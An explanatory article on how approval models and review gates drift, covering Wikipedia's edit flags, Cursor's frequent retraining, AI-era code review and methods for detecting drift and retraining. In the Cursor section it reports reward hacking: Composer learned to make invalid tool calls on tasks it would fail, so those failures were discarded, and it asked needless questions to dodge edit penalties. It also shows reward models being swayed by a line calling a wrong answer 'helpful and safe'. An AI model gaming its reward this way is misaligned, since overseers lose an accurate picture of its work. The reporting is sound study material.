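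The cause matters because the remedy for drift is to collect newer verdicts, and newer thumbs ratings would have reinforced this mistake. Checking the model's predictions against those ratings would not have revealed the mistake, because a model can make it and still predict perfectly which answers people will enjoy. The episode shows that a model of the wrong kind of approval can cause trouble within days, however recent its data, but it doesn't show how quickly approval models go out of date.

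### Flags on Wikipedia edits

Wikipedia's volunteers reject an edit by reverting it, which restores the page to an earlier version. In *ORES* (2019), Halfaker and Geiger describe a service that estimates, among other things, the probability that an edit is damaging. Wikipedia receives about 290,000 edits a day across all languages, and checking them at ten a minute would take 483 hours of work. A reasonably good model can cut that work by 90% and still leave almost all of the most blatant vandalism for people to check.

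The service's developers get labels from decisions editors have already recorded on the site and from campaigns in which volunteers label a sample of edits. The damage models learned from volunteers' labels and from edits by established editors, which the developers assumed were harmless. The labelling screen hid clues about an edit's author, such as whether the person had an account. One version for English Wikipedia caught 55% of the damaging edits in its labelled data. Only about a third of the edits it marked as damaging were, so an editor who reverted every marked edit would revert many good ones.

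*Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2020) measured how much these scores influenced editors. The study covered 23 language editions between January 2019 and March 2020 and examined RCFilters, an optional display that puts coloured flags beside recent edits whose scores exceed certain thresholds. It used a regression discontinuity design, which compares edits scoring just above a threshold with those scoring just below it. These edits are almost the same, but only those above the threshold are flagged, so a jump in the revert rate there was probably caused by the flag. The table gives approximate estimates for English Wikipedia, counting reverts within 48 hours.

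| Flag | Reverted just below the threshold | Reverted just above it |
|---|---|---|
| Maybe damaging | 5.6% | 17% |
| Likely damaging | 25% | 47% |
| Very likely damaging | 73% | 80% |

The last row is less reliable than the others, because on some editions bots automatically revert edits that pass the highest threshold.

The revert rate can rise without editors becoming stricter, because an edit that nobody reads survives. Suppose editors revert 20% of the borderline edits they read. If the flag raises the share they read from 28% to 86%, the revert rate rises from 5.6% to 17.2% with no change in standards. But the revert record would look the same if editors read no more edits than before and treated the flag as a reason to reject them.

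TeBlunthuis and colleagues looked for mistaken reverts by counting those that a third editor undid. Among reverted edits by unregistered users, the share of these undone reverts fell slightly at the "likely damaging" threshold, from 3.08% to 2.81%. If flags had led editors to reject a lot of harmless work, this share should have risen. The evidence is limited because a third editor may also see the flag and be less inclined to undo the revert.

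The flags also changed whose edits editors reverted. At the lowest threshold, a flag raised the revert rate from 13.5% to 19.2% for unregistered users and from 4.6% to 14.3% for registered ones, narrowing the gap. But among registered users, the rate rose much more for those without a profile page (5.6% to 18.1%) than for those with one (4% to 7.4%). A model trained on these reverts would learn a pattern that depended partly on which display the editors were using.

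### Whether flagged reverts became training labels

If a new model learns from reverts made while an older model was flagging edits, the older model's flags can affect the new model's training data. Suppose that half the edits of one kind score just above the "maybe damaging" threshold and half just below. Editors then revert about 11% of them overall, twice the rate for the unflagged half. A model trained on those records would rate such edits as more likely to be damaging, flag more of them and so cause more reverts.

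Wikipedia has had the conditions for this. *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* (Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues, 2023) describes a replacement for the ORES damage model, trained to predict whether an edit would be reverted. The team used edits from 47 language editions between January and July 2022, when ORES was still in service. They removed edits made by bots and cleaned up edit wars, in which people repeatedly revert one another. None of the filters they describe separates reverts prompted by a flag from other reverts. Removing edits made by bots also doesn't necessarily remove people's edits that a bot reverted, so some labels may not record a person's judgment.

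The test used edits from the following week, when editors could still see ORES flags. A model could therefore score well even if it had learned the flags' influence on editors in addition to editors' own judgment.

There is no direct evidence that reverts of flagged edits distorted the new model. TeBlunthuis and colleagues measured how flags affected editors but did not follow the reverts into later training data, and Trokhymovych and colleagues did not compare labels from flagged and unflagged edits. Volunteers' labels could offer some protection if the volunteers don't see the scores. A direct test would be to train one model on ordinary reverts and another on reverts from a random set of edits whose flags editors couldn't see. If the first model gave higher scores than the second to the kinds of edits ORES used to flag, that would show that the flags had influenced the model through the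 reverts.

Such a loop would be tighter where a model can act without human review. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (2025) presents a vandalism model for Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database, which receives about ten edits a second. The model's scores can rank edits for human patrollers or, with a stricter threshold, trigger automatic reverts. If developers later counted those reverts as rejections, they would be training on the model's own decisions.

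### Coding tools that retrain on users' reactions

Cursor trains its models on users' reactions much more often, every couple of hours. Tab, the suggestion model that learns from acceptances and rejections, handles more than 400 million requests a day, according to Jain. The training method requires recent data because its formula for improving the model holds only for suggestions made by the version being updated, and after each update the existing data come from an earlier version. The company's stated reason for retraining so often is therefore artifact shift caused by its own updates, which would occur even if programmers' preferences never changed.

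An older alternative is a separate approval model. Jain describes a 2022 finding by Parth Thakkar that GitHub Copilot, a competing tool, calculated a score from 11 inputs, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed no suggestion if the score was below 15%. Cursor's best guess is that the score predicted acceptance. It is easier to check whether a separate score is out of date, because its owner can compare predicted and actual acceptance rates. Tab makes the same decision inside the model that writes the suggestions, and that model need not produce an explicit probability of acceptance.

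In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a similar process for Composer, Cursor's model for longer programming tasks. They report that Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours. The company collects users' responses to the current version, converts them into rewards, updates the model and tests it before release. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%.

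These are Cursor's own figures, published without sample sizes or margins of error. They suggest that training on users' reactions improved the product, but not how much of the gain came from keeping up with drift, since more training alone may also improve a model. Cursor could test for drift by keeping a random group of users on an old version for several months. A fall in that version's results on similar tasks would suggest drift, although users might also become less satisfied with it after trying better tools. An edit can also stay in the code because nobody has examined it.

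The reward still had problems despite frequent retraining. Composer often has to call tools, for example to read a file, and Cursor originally discarded training examples in which the call was invalid. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the negative reward. Suppose it would succeed at six tasks out of ten, with a reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure, for an average of 0.2. If it makes invalid calls on the four tasks it would fail, the average over the remaining examples is 1, although it has solved no more tasks. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

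In another case, part of the reward for Cursor's Composer depended on the edits it made, so the model could avoid a penalty by asking a clarifying question instead of attempting a risky edit. Questions are useful when a request is unclear, but the reward gave the model no reason to stop asking them. When Cursor's monitoring showed that the model was making fewer edits, the company changed the reward. Faster retraining alone would have made the problem worse, because the newest data would have carried the same incentive.

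The five-hour cycle also depends on quick feedback from users. Jackson and colleagues say that users currently respond within about an hour of an edit, but the team expects future systems to work for several hours before anyone looks at the result. If a task takes ten hours and Cursor releases a version every five, the model will be two versions old by the time the user judges its work. The company expects this feedback to be less frequent but clearer, because people will judge a finished result. GitHub appears to update more slowly. It describes several major updates to Copilot's next-edit suggestion model since the model's launch. Neither company has published a comparison showing which retraining schedule works best.

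### A mandate to double output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. Output meant the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) merged into the product per engineer. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

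Developers who were active in a given month submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61. Using AI accounts for only part of the increase in pull requests, a factor of 1.46 in the researchers' main estimate, which strictly controls for company-wide changes. By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

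Over the study period, the number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 91% | 85% |
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| With an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

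He and colleagues call the merge rate essentially flat. It fell from 91% to 85%, a small change next to the others, but the unmerged share rose by two-thirds, from 9% to 15%.

Even a flat merge rate would not show that review standards had stayed the same. Suppose 10% of pull requests have serious flaws. Reviewers catch and reject 90% of those and merge everything else, so the merge rate is 91%. If the flawed share rises to 30% and hurried reviewers catch only 30% of those, the merge rate is still 91%. But the share of all pull requests that are flawed and merged rises from 1% to 21%, even though the reviewers would reject the same flaws as before if they noticed them.

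The overall merge rate also includes pull requests that no person reviewed. If those always merged 95% of the time, the published shares would imply that the merge rate for human-reviewed code fell from about 91% to 80%, because reviewers became stricter or the code became worse. But if the rate for reviewed code stayed at 91%, the overall fall could have come entirely from unreviewed pull requests, of which about 73% would then have merged in the later period. He and colleagues don't publish separate merge rates for the two groups, so either is possible. They do note that the merge rate is weak evidence of quality once review becomes lenient or automated.

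Problems found after merging are a better guide to code quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and authors were not disproportionately likely to submit bug fixes after merging AI-labelled code. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But both measures miss defects that nobody has found yet, and people may take longer to find defects if they read less of the code.

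People may be commenting less because automated reviewers have already dealt with obvious faults, rather than because they are reviewing carelessly. AI-labelled pull requests also received about 9% more human comments than comparable ones by the same authors in the same month, and took about 20% longer from first human review to completion. At least when people reviewed AI-written code, they did not simply approve it without scrutiny.

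Other projects show a similar decline in commenting. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations with AI-related projects. People continued to review about 80% of pull requests with no detectable AI use, but by June 2026 reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46% of their early-2024 level for those pull requests and to 36% for pull requests that used AI. Longer, more repetitive code could explain part of this decline, since it adds lines without giving reviewers more to discuss. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, most pull requests that people produced with AI closed without explicit review.

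The merge record at such a company is a poor source of human verdicts for training an approval model. If developers treated every merge as approval, the model would learn partly from code that only an automated reviewer had checked. Pull requests with written human comments would be better evidence, and their number rose by about two-thirds, because the total tripled while their share roughly halved (3.1 × 21 / 39 ≈ 1.7). But someone decides which pull requests get human comments, so a model trained only on those could be wrong about the rest.

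### The missing comparison

These reports cover people doing real work, at volumes no laboratory could reproduce. A revert removes someone's contribution to an encyclopedia, and a merged pull request changes a product that customers use. The reports also show problems that a short experiment would probably miss, such as Composer's broken tool calls and the shift from human to automated review.

Most reports from systems in use lack a suitable control group. He et al. could compare the output of AI users with that of 113 developers who never adopted the tracked tools, but everyone's code went through the same company's overloaded review process, so the comparison can't show how people would have reviewed code without AI. TeBlunthuis et al. had a better comparison at the thresholds for flagging edits, but it applies only to edits that scored close to those thresholds. They also tried to compare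 moderation before and after Wikipedia introduced ORES, but revert rates varied too much over time to isolate the effect.

The records also don't contain the verdict a reviewer would have given on the same item without the model's influence. If an editor reverts a flagged edit, nobody knows whether she would have reverted it, or even read it, without the flag. Controlled experiments on exposure show that people's standards can change, but they don't measure how often this happens among working reviewers. Wikipedia could get part of this missing information, including for edits far from any threshold, by hiding the flags on a random sample of edits.

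## Detecting drift and deciding when to retrain

One way to check whether a gate is still accurate is to hide its influence on a random sample of work. Most other methods come from research on concept drift. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues) uses that term mainly for changes over time in the relation between a model's inputs and the outcome it predicts. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) calls this real drift and contrasts it with virtual drift, in which only the inputs change.

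For an approval model, artifact shift is virtual drift and norm change is real drift. A change in the reviewer mix also counts as real drift if the model's inputs don't identify the reviewer. No single monitor can distinguish all three changes.

### Tests on incoming artifacts

The easiest monitors to run compare recent artifacts with older ones and need no human verdicts. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test does this for one measurement at a time, such as the length of a code change, by finding the largest gap between the old and new cumulative distributions. If 40% of old changes had fewer than 50 lines but only 15% of recent ones do, the largest gap is at least 25 percentage points.

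The Discriminative Drift Detector, which Khan and Sadaoui also describe, checks many measurements together by training a classifier to tell old artifacts from recent ones. If the two sets are alike, the classifier's AUC stays near 50%, which is chance level. The detector signals drift when the AUC passes a chosen threshold.

Tests like these also raise alarms when nothing important has changed. A company that tests 40 measurements every week at the 5% level will get two false alarms a week on average, even if its artifacts never change. Real changes can be harmless too, for example if developers adopt longer variable names and reviewers don't mind. An alarm is a good reason to collect verdicts on the new work, but it doesn't show that the gate has become less accurate. The tests also can't detect norm change, because reviewers can change their minds about every artifact while the artifacts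 stay the same.

### Running error rates

Other detectors compare the gate's predictions with human verdicts as they arrive, so they can respond to any source of drift that changes the error rate. A well-known example is ADWIN (adaptive windowing), which Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, designed so that users don't have to guess how quickly change will happen. It works as follows:

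1. After each human verdict, add a 1 to a window of recent results if the gate was wrong and a 0 if it was right.
2. Split the window into an older and a newer part, and compare their error rates. Do this for many different split points.
3. If any difference exceeds a threshold, signal a change and discard the older results.
4. Otherwise, keep all the results and let the window grow.

The threshold is

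ε = √(ln(4n / δ) / (2m)), where 1/m = 1/n_old + 1/n_new

Here n is the number of results in the window, n_old and n_new are the sizes of its two parts, and δ controls the risk of a false alarm. With 1,000 results in each part and δ at 0.05, m is 500 and the threshold is 11 percentage points. A gate that used to be wrong 10% of the time would have to be wrong 21% of the time to trigger the alarm. Detecting a rise of three points would take about 16,400 results in each part.

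The threshold is high because ADWIN tests many splits after every verdict and has to limit the risk of a false alarm across all of them. With this threshold, ADWIN has proven limits on its rates of false alarms and missed changes. Common implementations use a lower threshold based on the variance of the errors, so they react sooner.

Tests on artificial data may not show which detector suits a company. Khan and Sadaoui compared five detectors that treat the error rate like a measurement in factory quality control. The one based on Fisher's exact test did best on artificial data with sudden changes, but worst on real records of electricity prices and network traffic. In every test, the detector received the right answer after each prediction, which rarely happens with a gate.

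### Why a gate's own records mislead

A company may have people judge only the items its approval model passes. Suppose the model passes 900 of 1,000 items and people approve 855 of them. The company records 95% accuracy. If people would now also approve 60 of the 100 rejected items, the company misses those 60 errors because nobody reviews rejected items. The model was right to reject only the other 40, so its true agreement with people is (855 + 40) / 1,000 = 89.5%.

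Recorded accuracy can rise as the gate gets worse. If reviewers become more lenient, they approve more of the 900 items that passed, which raises recorded accuracy. They would also approve more of the 100 rejected items, so the gate is wrongly blocking more work than before. An error-rate detector that uses only the passed items would report an improvement.

Statisticians studied this problem long before approval models existed. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces it to verification bias in medicine, which Begg and Greenes described in 1983. A diagnostic test can look more or less accurate than it is if doctors confirm the diagnosis only in selected patients. Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised the problem for machine learning in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). In their bail example, a court finds out whether a defendant would return for a hearing only if the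 judge releases him, so the known outcomes don't come from a random sample of defendants.

The usual correction for an unrepresentative sample is to give more weight to items that resemble the missing ones. But a gate with a fixed passing score may leave some kinds of work with no verdicts to reweight. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard corrections often fail even when the data contain everything that influenced the decisions. It proposes filling in some missing labels with the experts' decisions where experts consistently decide the same way. This would be risky for detecting norm change, because a kind of design that reviewers consistently rejected two years ago would keep its old label.

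Retraining only on the items that passed can do more damage. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove this in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* with a small example, adapted here to approval. Of all submissions, 90% are designs of a new type and 10% are of an old type, and people would approve every one. The model has one adjustable number, which can be zero (neutral) or favour the old type. If people judged every submission, retraining would set the number to zero, and the gate would pass both types. But a gate that starts with even a slight preference for the old type passes only old designs. People approve all of them, and retraining on those verdicts makes the preference as strong as the model allows. This happens even though people's standards haven't changed and every verdict collected is correct.

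The remedy Valdrighi and colleagues propose is to estimate a range for the approval probability of each rejected item and train against a near-worst case within it. For a simple linear model, the distance between the result of one such retraining and the result with every verdict is at most proportional to

share of items rejected × average width of the range for those items

If the gate rejects 10% of items and the company knows nothing about them, each range runs from 0 to 1, and the product of the rejection rate and the range width is 0.10. Narrowing the ranges to a width of 0.4 reduces the product to 0.04. In a lending simulation, this method performed almost as well as retraining with complete information.

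### Audit samples

Reviewers can evaluate a rejected design without anyone building it, whereas a bail judge has to release a defendant to learn what he would do. A company can therefore recover the missing verdicts by having people judge a random selection of items, called an audit sample, regardless of what the approval gate decided.

In the example with 100 rejected items, auditing one in ten would on average reveal six that people would now approve. Each audited item represents ten, so the estimate is 60 wrongful rejections. A sample of ten is too small to rely on, because six approvals out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 31% to 83%. After ten such batches, with 60 approvals among 100 audited items, the range would be 50% to 69%.

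The company can audit rejected items at a higher rate than passed ones as long as it records the rates and weights the results accordingly. It should hide the gate's decisions from the auditors so they aren't swayed, and mix audited items with ordinary work, because a reviewer who knows that a pile contains only rejects may look harder for flaws.

### How many verdicts a test needs

Suppose the gate agreed with people 90% of the time when it was new, and the company wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 87%, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. The number of fresh verdicts needed is

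n = (1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.84 × √(0.87 × 0.13))² / 0.03² ≈ 840

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution's values for the 5% level and the 80% chance. At 15 minutes per verdict, 840 verdicts take 210 hours. Larger falls take far fewer verdicts to detect, about 320 for a fall to 85% and about 86 for a fall to 80%. A fall to 89% takes about 7,200.

This calculation assumes the original 90% is exact. If that figure also comes from a sample, the company needs about 1,770 verdicts from each period. The verdicts must come from a random sample of all the work, and from enough reviewers that one person's habits don't dominate the result.

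The test needs far fewer verdicts than ADWIN to detect a three-point change because it checks once, at a sample size chosen in advance. But a company that repeats a 5% test every week on new data has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95^52). Testing at the 0.1% level would lower that to about 5%, but each test would need more verdicts.

### Combining human and model verdicts

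Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes a small human sample go further. A model judges a large number of items, people judge a small random sample that the model also judges, and the difference between them on that sample corrects the model's average:

estimate = model's average on the large set + average of (human verdict − model verdict) on the sample

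For example, a model approves 80% of 10,000 items. On a separate random sample of 400, it approves 79% but people approve only 72%. Subtracting this 7-point gap from 80% gives an estimate that people would approve 73% of items. If only the model approved 9% of the sample and only people approved another 2%, the typical error of this estimate is about 1.7 percentage points. Using the 400 human verdicts alone would give a typical error of 2.2 points, and it would take about 720 verdicts to match the combined estimate.

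The method corrects a biased or outdated model, but only if the human verdicts are recent. A sample from last year would correct the model's average to last year's standards. The sample must also be drawn from all the work, since verdicts on passed items can't correct the model's errors on rejected ones.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on how much such methods can save. They consider a judge that evaluates another model's outputs, with people's verdicts as the truth. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's, no unbiased method that treats the verdicts as simple pass-or-fail data can make the human sample worth more than

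1 / (1 − ρ²) times its size

They then showed that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge agrees with people at least half the time but no more often than people approve the evaluated model's outputs. In that case, the judge can at best halve the number of human verdicts needed, however many items it judges. In the example, people approve 72% of the work and the judge agrees with them 89% of the time, so this limit doesn't apply. It would apply if AI systems improved until people approved 92% of their work while the judge's agreement stayed at 89%.

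In tests on multiple-choice questions and chatbot answers, the possible saving was usually below half. The main exception was strong models judging a much weaker one. Judges can also save more if judging is much easier than doing the task. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it evaluates, the limit rises from a factor of two to a factor of four.

High agreement alone doesn't make a judge useful. When people approve 90% of the work, a judge that approves everything agrees with them 90% of the time but identifies none of the bad work. Dorner and colleagues also show that a judge with 90% agreement can overstate or understate a model's approval rate by up to 10 points. Two models' approval rates would then have to differ by more than 20 points for the judge to rank them reliably.

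### Anchor items and overlapping reviewers

An audit sample can show that the gate agrees with people less often than it did at the last audit, but not whether the work changed, the reviewers changed, or both. Anchor items keep the work fixed because people review the same items again. If the same kind of reviewers approved 60% of a set of anchors in January and approve 50% in July, and the difference is too large to be noise, their standards have probably changed.

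A single anchor per person, as in the Duke study by Zhang and colleagues, is too noisy to measure that person's drift. Averaging over several anchors reduces the noise. If the change in a person's rating on one anchor has a standard deviation of 2.2 points, the average change over 20 anchors has a standard deviation of about 0.5, assuming the noise on each is independent.

The set should include clearly good, clearly bad and borderline work. In the experiments on exposure, standards shifted mainly on borderline items, so clear cases alone would not reveal such a change. But borderline verdicts are the noisiest, so borderline items need to be judged more times.

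Anchors also go out of date. Reviewers may remember them, and a set chosen before AI-written code became common may be a poor measure of standards for current work. Showing each anchor to different reviewers of the same kind avoids the memory problem but makes changes in individual reviewers' judgments harder to track. A company can also replace a fifth of the set every quarter and have reviewers judge the old and new anchors together to keep the series comparable. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) recommends a similar mixture for AI benchmarks, with stable anchors, fresh items kept hidden until the test, dated releases, and periodic checks against people.

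Before reviewers leave, a company can measure the effect of replacing them by having the old and new reviewers judge the same 200 items without seeing each other's verdicts. Suppose the old reviewers approve 30 items that the new ones reject, and the new ones approve 12 that the old ones reject. If these 42 disagreements were only judgment noise, they would split about evenly, and the chance of a split this uneven would be below 1%. The new reviewers are therefore stricter, with an approval rate that is (30 − 12) / 200 = 9 percentage points lower.

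### Disagreement among models and uncertain cases

A company can also train several approval models on different parts of its data and watch how often they disagree. The models tend to agree on familiar work but less so on unfamiliar work, so growing disagreement suggests artifact shift. ADWIN accepts any numerical input, so when verdicts are scarce, a company can give it a measure of uncertainty instead of errors. *An Empirical Study of Uncertainty Estimation Techniques for Detecting Drift* (2023) tested this idea.

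Disagreement between models is a poor guide to norm change. If all the models were trained on old verdicts, they can make the same confident predictions about work that reviewers now judge differently. Detecting the change this way requires models trained on data of different ages. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) describes a method called Paired Learners, which compares a model trained on recent data with one trained on all the data. If the recent model predicts new verdicts better, some of the old data has probably become misleading. The comparison needs human verdicts, and it works best when recent ones are plentiful, because a model trained on few examples may predict worse for that reason alone.

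Many gates refer uncertain cases to people, as Drexler proposed. A rising share of referrals is a useful warning that the work has changed. But an outdated gate doesn't refer the cases it gets wrong with high confidence. The cases it does refer are the hardest to judge, so they are misleading about overall accuracy. Random audits are therefore still needed even when people see every uncertain case.

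### Unstable reward models and judges that check each other

Some errors look like drift but were present from the start. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) calls a reward model unstable on a pair of answers if the model's preference switches, but people's does not, when the answers are reworded without changing their meaning. In one example, adding a warning to a correct answer about the Declaration of Independence, and a line calling a wrong answer helpful and safe, made the model prefer the wrong one.

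A company can test for this at any time by giving an unchanged model the original and reworded versions of the same answers. If the model's choice reverses but people's choices don't, the fault is in the model, and training on new verdicts of the same kind may not correct it. The study's remedy reduces the influence of internal features that react strongly to rewording, without retraining the reward model.

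Instability and drift can occur together. If a company switches to a code-writing model that phrases its comments differently, the gate's accuracy may fall suddenly. The change in phrasing is artifact shift, but it lowers accuracy only because the gate relied on phrasing.

Monitoring is least reliable when models check other models. Ulurmak and Kurban use the term "meta-evaluation drift" for what happens when a chain of model judges becomes more consistent internally while moving away from people's judgments. Model judges often share preferences, for example for long answers or bulleted lists. Suppose two judges each agree with people on 85% of items and make the same mistakes on the rest, so they agree with each other 100% of the time. If people grow tired of bulleted lists, each judge's agreement with them may fall to 70%, while the judges' agreement with each other stays at 100%. Adding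 a third judge with the same preferences would make their verdicts look even more certain.

The data meant to check model judgments can itself include model judgments. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that human experts scored only 15 of its 54 code-quality cases, while a model calibrated to those experts labelled the other 39. Its agreement figures therefore mostly compare one model with another, and all the models came from the same family.

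Known error rates can correct a judge's results, but these rates also go out of date. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) criticises evaluations that treat a judge's output as the truth, and builds the judge's error rates into the estimate. The simplest version of such a correction is

true approval rate = (judge's approval rate − F) / (T − F)

T is the share of good work that the judge approves, and F is the share of bad work that it approves, where people decide which work is good. If T is 90%, F is 20% and the judge approves 76% of all items, the true share of good work is (0.76 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 80%. If people then become stricter and F rises to 40%, the unchanged judge still approves 76%, but the true share is now (0.76 − 0.40) / (0.90 − 0.40) = 72%. A company using the old error rates would still report 80%.

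### From signal to response

Once a monitor raises an alarm, the company has to find the source, because the right response depends on the source. The experiments on keeping or discounting old labels explain most of the last column.

| Source of drift | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact shift | Artifact tests raise an alarm and audits find more errors on new kinds of work, while verdicts on anchors stay the same | Collect verdicts on the new work and keep the old ones |
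| Reviewer mix | Old and new reviewers judge the same items differently, while each group's own verdicts stay steady | Weight verdicts by reviewer group, or settle on a shared standard |
| Norm change | The same kinds of reviewers change their verdicts on anchors | Discount or replace old verdicts, and reset the passing score if reviewers have become equally stricter about everything |
| Influence of the gate | Reviewers who see gated work change their verdicts on anchors more than reviewers who don't | Choose which standard to follow before retraining |

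Several rows may apply at once. If audits find more errors but no other signal has changed, the cause may be noise, a fault in the gate or a kind of work that the anchors don't cover. In that case, auditing more items is a better first step than retraining.

### Scheduled, triggered and continuous retraining

A fixed schedule is the simplest policy. It needs no detector, and the company can plan for the cost. But if standards change suddenly the day after a quarterly retraining, the gate stays out of date for nearly three months. On average, a sudden change goes uncorrected for half the interval. A schedule also retrains the gate when nothing has changed, which wastes money and may make the gate slightly worse if the new training set is smaller or noisier.

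With triggered retraining, the company acts only when a monitor signals drift. Several detectors that Khan and Sadaoui describe have two thresholds. At the warning level, the system starts storing new verdicts, and at the drift level it retrains on them. One detector tracks the lowest error rate so far. If that was 10% with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the warning comes when the current error rate plus its standard deviation reaches 12%, and the drift signal at 13%.

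A retraining trigger can't fire until enough audit verdicts have come in. At 100 audits a week, collecting the 840 verdicts needed to detect a three-point fall takes more than eight weeks, so retraining on a quarterly schedule could be almost as quick. Triggers are most useful for large, sudden changes, which can be detected with few verdicts.

Continuous retraining updates the model with every new batch, without waiting for proof of drift. Khan and Sadaoui consider this approach suited to gradual change but say it takes a lot of computing time. Cursor's suggestion model, which gets a new version every couple of hours, is close to this approach. As with discounting old verdicts too quickly, the model may fit noise, such as one strict reviewer's busy week. Continuous updates also make slow changes harder to notice, because each version differs little from the one before. Keeping an old version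 and running it on the same audit sample as the current one would show the total change.

Whichever policy a company chooses, it can test the retrained model before using it. It should run the old and new models on the same recent audit sample, which neither was trained on. Suppose the sample has 500 items and the models differ on 60 of them, with the new model right on 38 and the old one on 22. The new model is 3.2 points more accurate, but if the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in twenty. The company may want to wait for more audits.

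The decision to retrain depends on cost as well as accuracy. If a gate makes 10,000 decisions a month, a three-point fall in agreement means 300 more wrong decisions. At $20 each, that costs $6,000 a month. If retraining needs 2,000 new verdicts at $5 each, it costs $10,000 and pays for itself in under two months, provided it restores the lost agreement. For a gate that makes 500 decisions a month, the same fall costs $300 a month, and retraining would take almost three years to pay off. A single wrong approval with severe consequences would change this calculation.

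None of these policies protects against a change in standards that the gate itself caused. A gate retrained on the stricter verdicts will pass the test on the audit sample, as in the calculation of a rising cut-off, so the retraining will look justified.

### A comparison group

To detect this influence, a company can randomly assign reviewers to two groups. One works behind the gate as usual, while the other reviews a random sample of all submissions and never sees the gate's predictions. Both groups periodically judge the same anchors.

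Suppose both groups approve 60% of the anchors at the start. A year later, the reviewers behind the gate approve 50% and the comparison group approves 57%. Three points of the gated reviewers' drop have causes unrelated to the gate, such as new rules or better tools, and the other seven come from the gate's influence. The company might retrain on the comparison group's verdicts, or use them to decide how much to rely on the gated reviewers' verdicts.

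Detecting a difference between 50% and 57% takes about 800 independent verdicts from each group, and verdicts from the same person are not fully independent. If each reviewer judges 40 anchors and the correlation between her verdicts is only 0.05, the company needs nearly three times as many verdicts, or about 60 reviewers per group. Comparing each reviewer with her own verdicts from before the gate would reduce the number of reviewers needed. Few companies have that many reviewers to spare, so most would have to run the comparison for several years or detect only large effects.

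Members of the comparison group also lose time to bad work that the gate would have blocked. They may still pick up the gate's standards by talking to colleagues, reading shared guidelines or using software that the gate has shaped. This would make the groups more alike, so the measured difference would understate the gate's influence. Rotating people through the group would spread the extra work, but those who have recently worked behind the gate may bring its standards with them.

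### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act sets monitoring rules for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. A gate that only judges code changes would not normally count as high-risk, but it could if the company also used its scores to evaluate the engineers.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and to perform consistently throughout their life. For systems that continue to learn after release, it also addresses feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence future inputs. A gate that retrains on verdicts it has influenced closely fits this description. Developers must eliminate the risk of such loops or reduce it as far as possible, and take suitable measures against any that remain.

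Article 72 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system or sells it under its own name, to set up a monitoring system and a written plan for it. The provider must actively collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life to check that it still complies with the Act. Records of passed items alone would be weak evidence of compliance because they omit items that were wrongly rejected.

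These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The Act doesn't set a retraining interval or a maximum loss of accuracy, so providers will have to justify their own.
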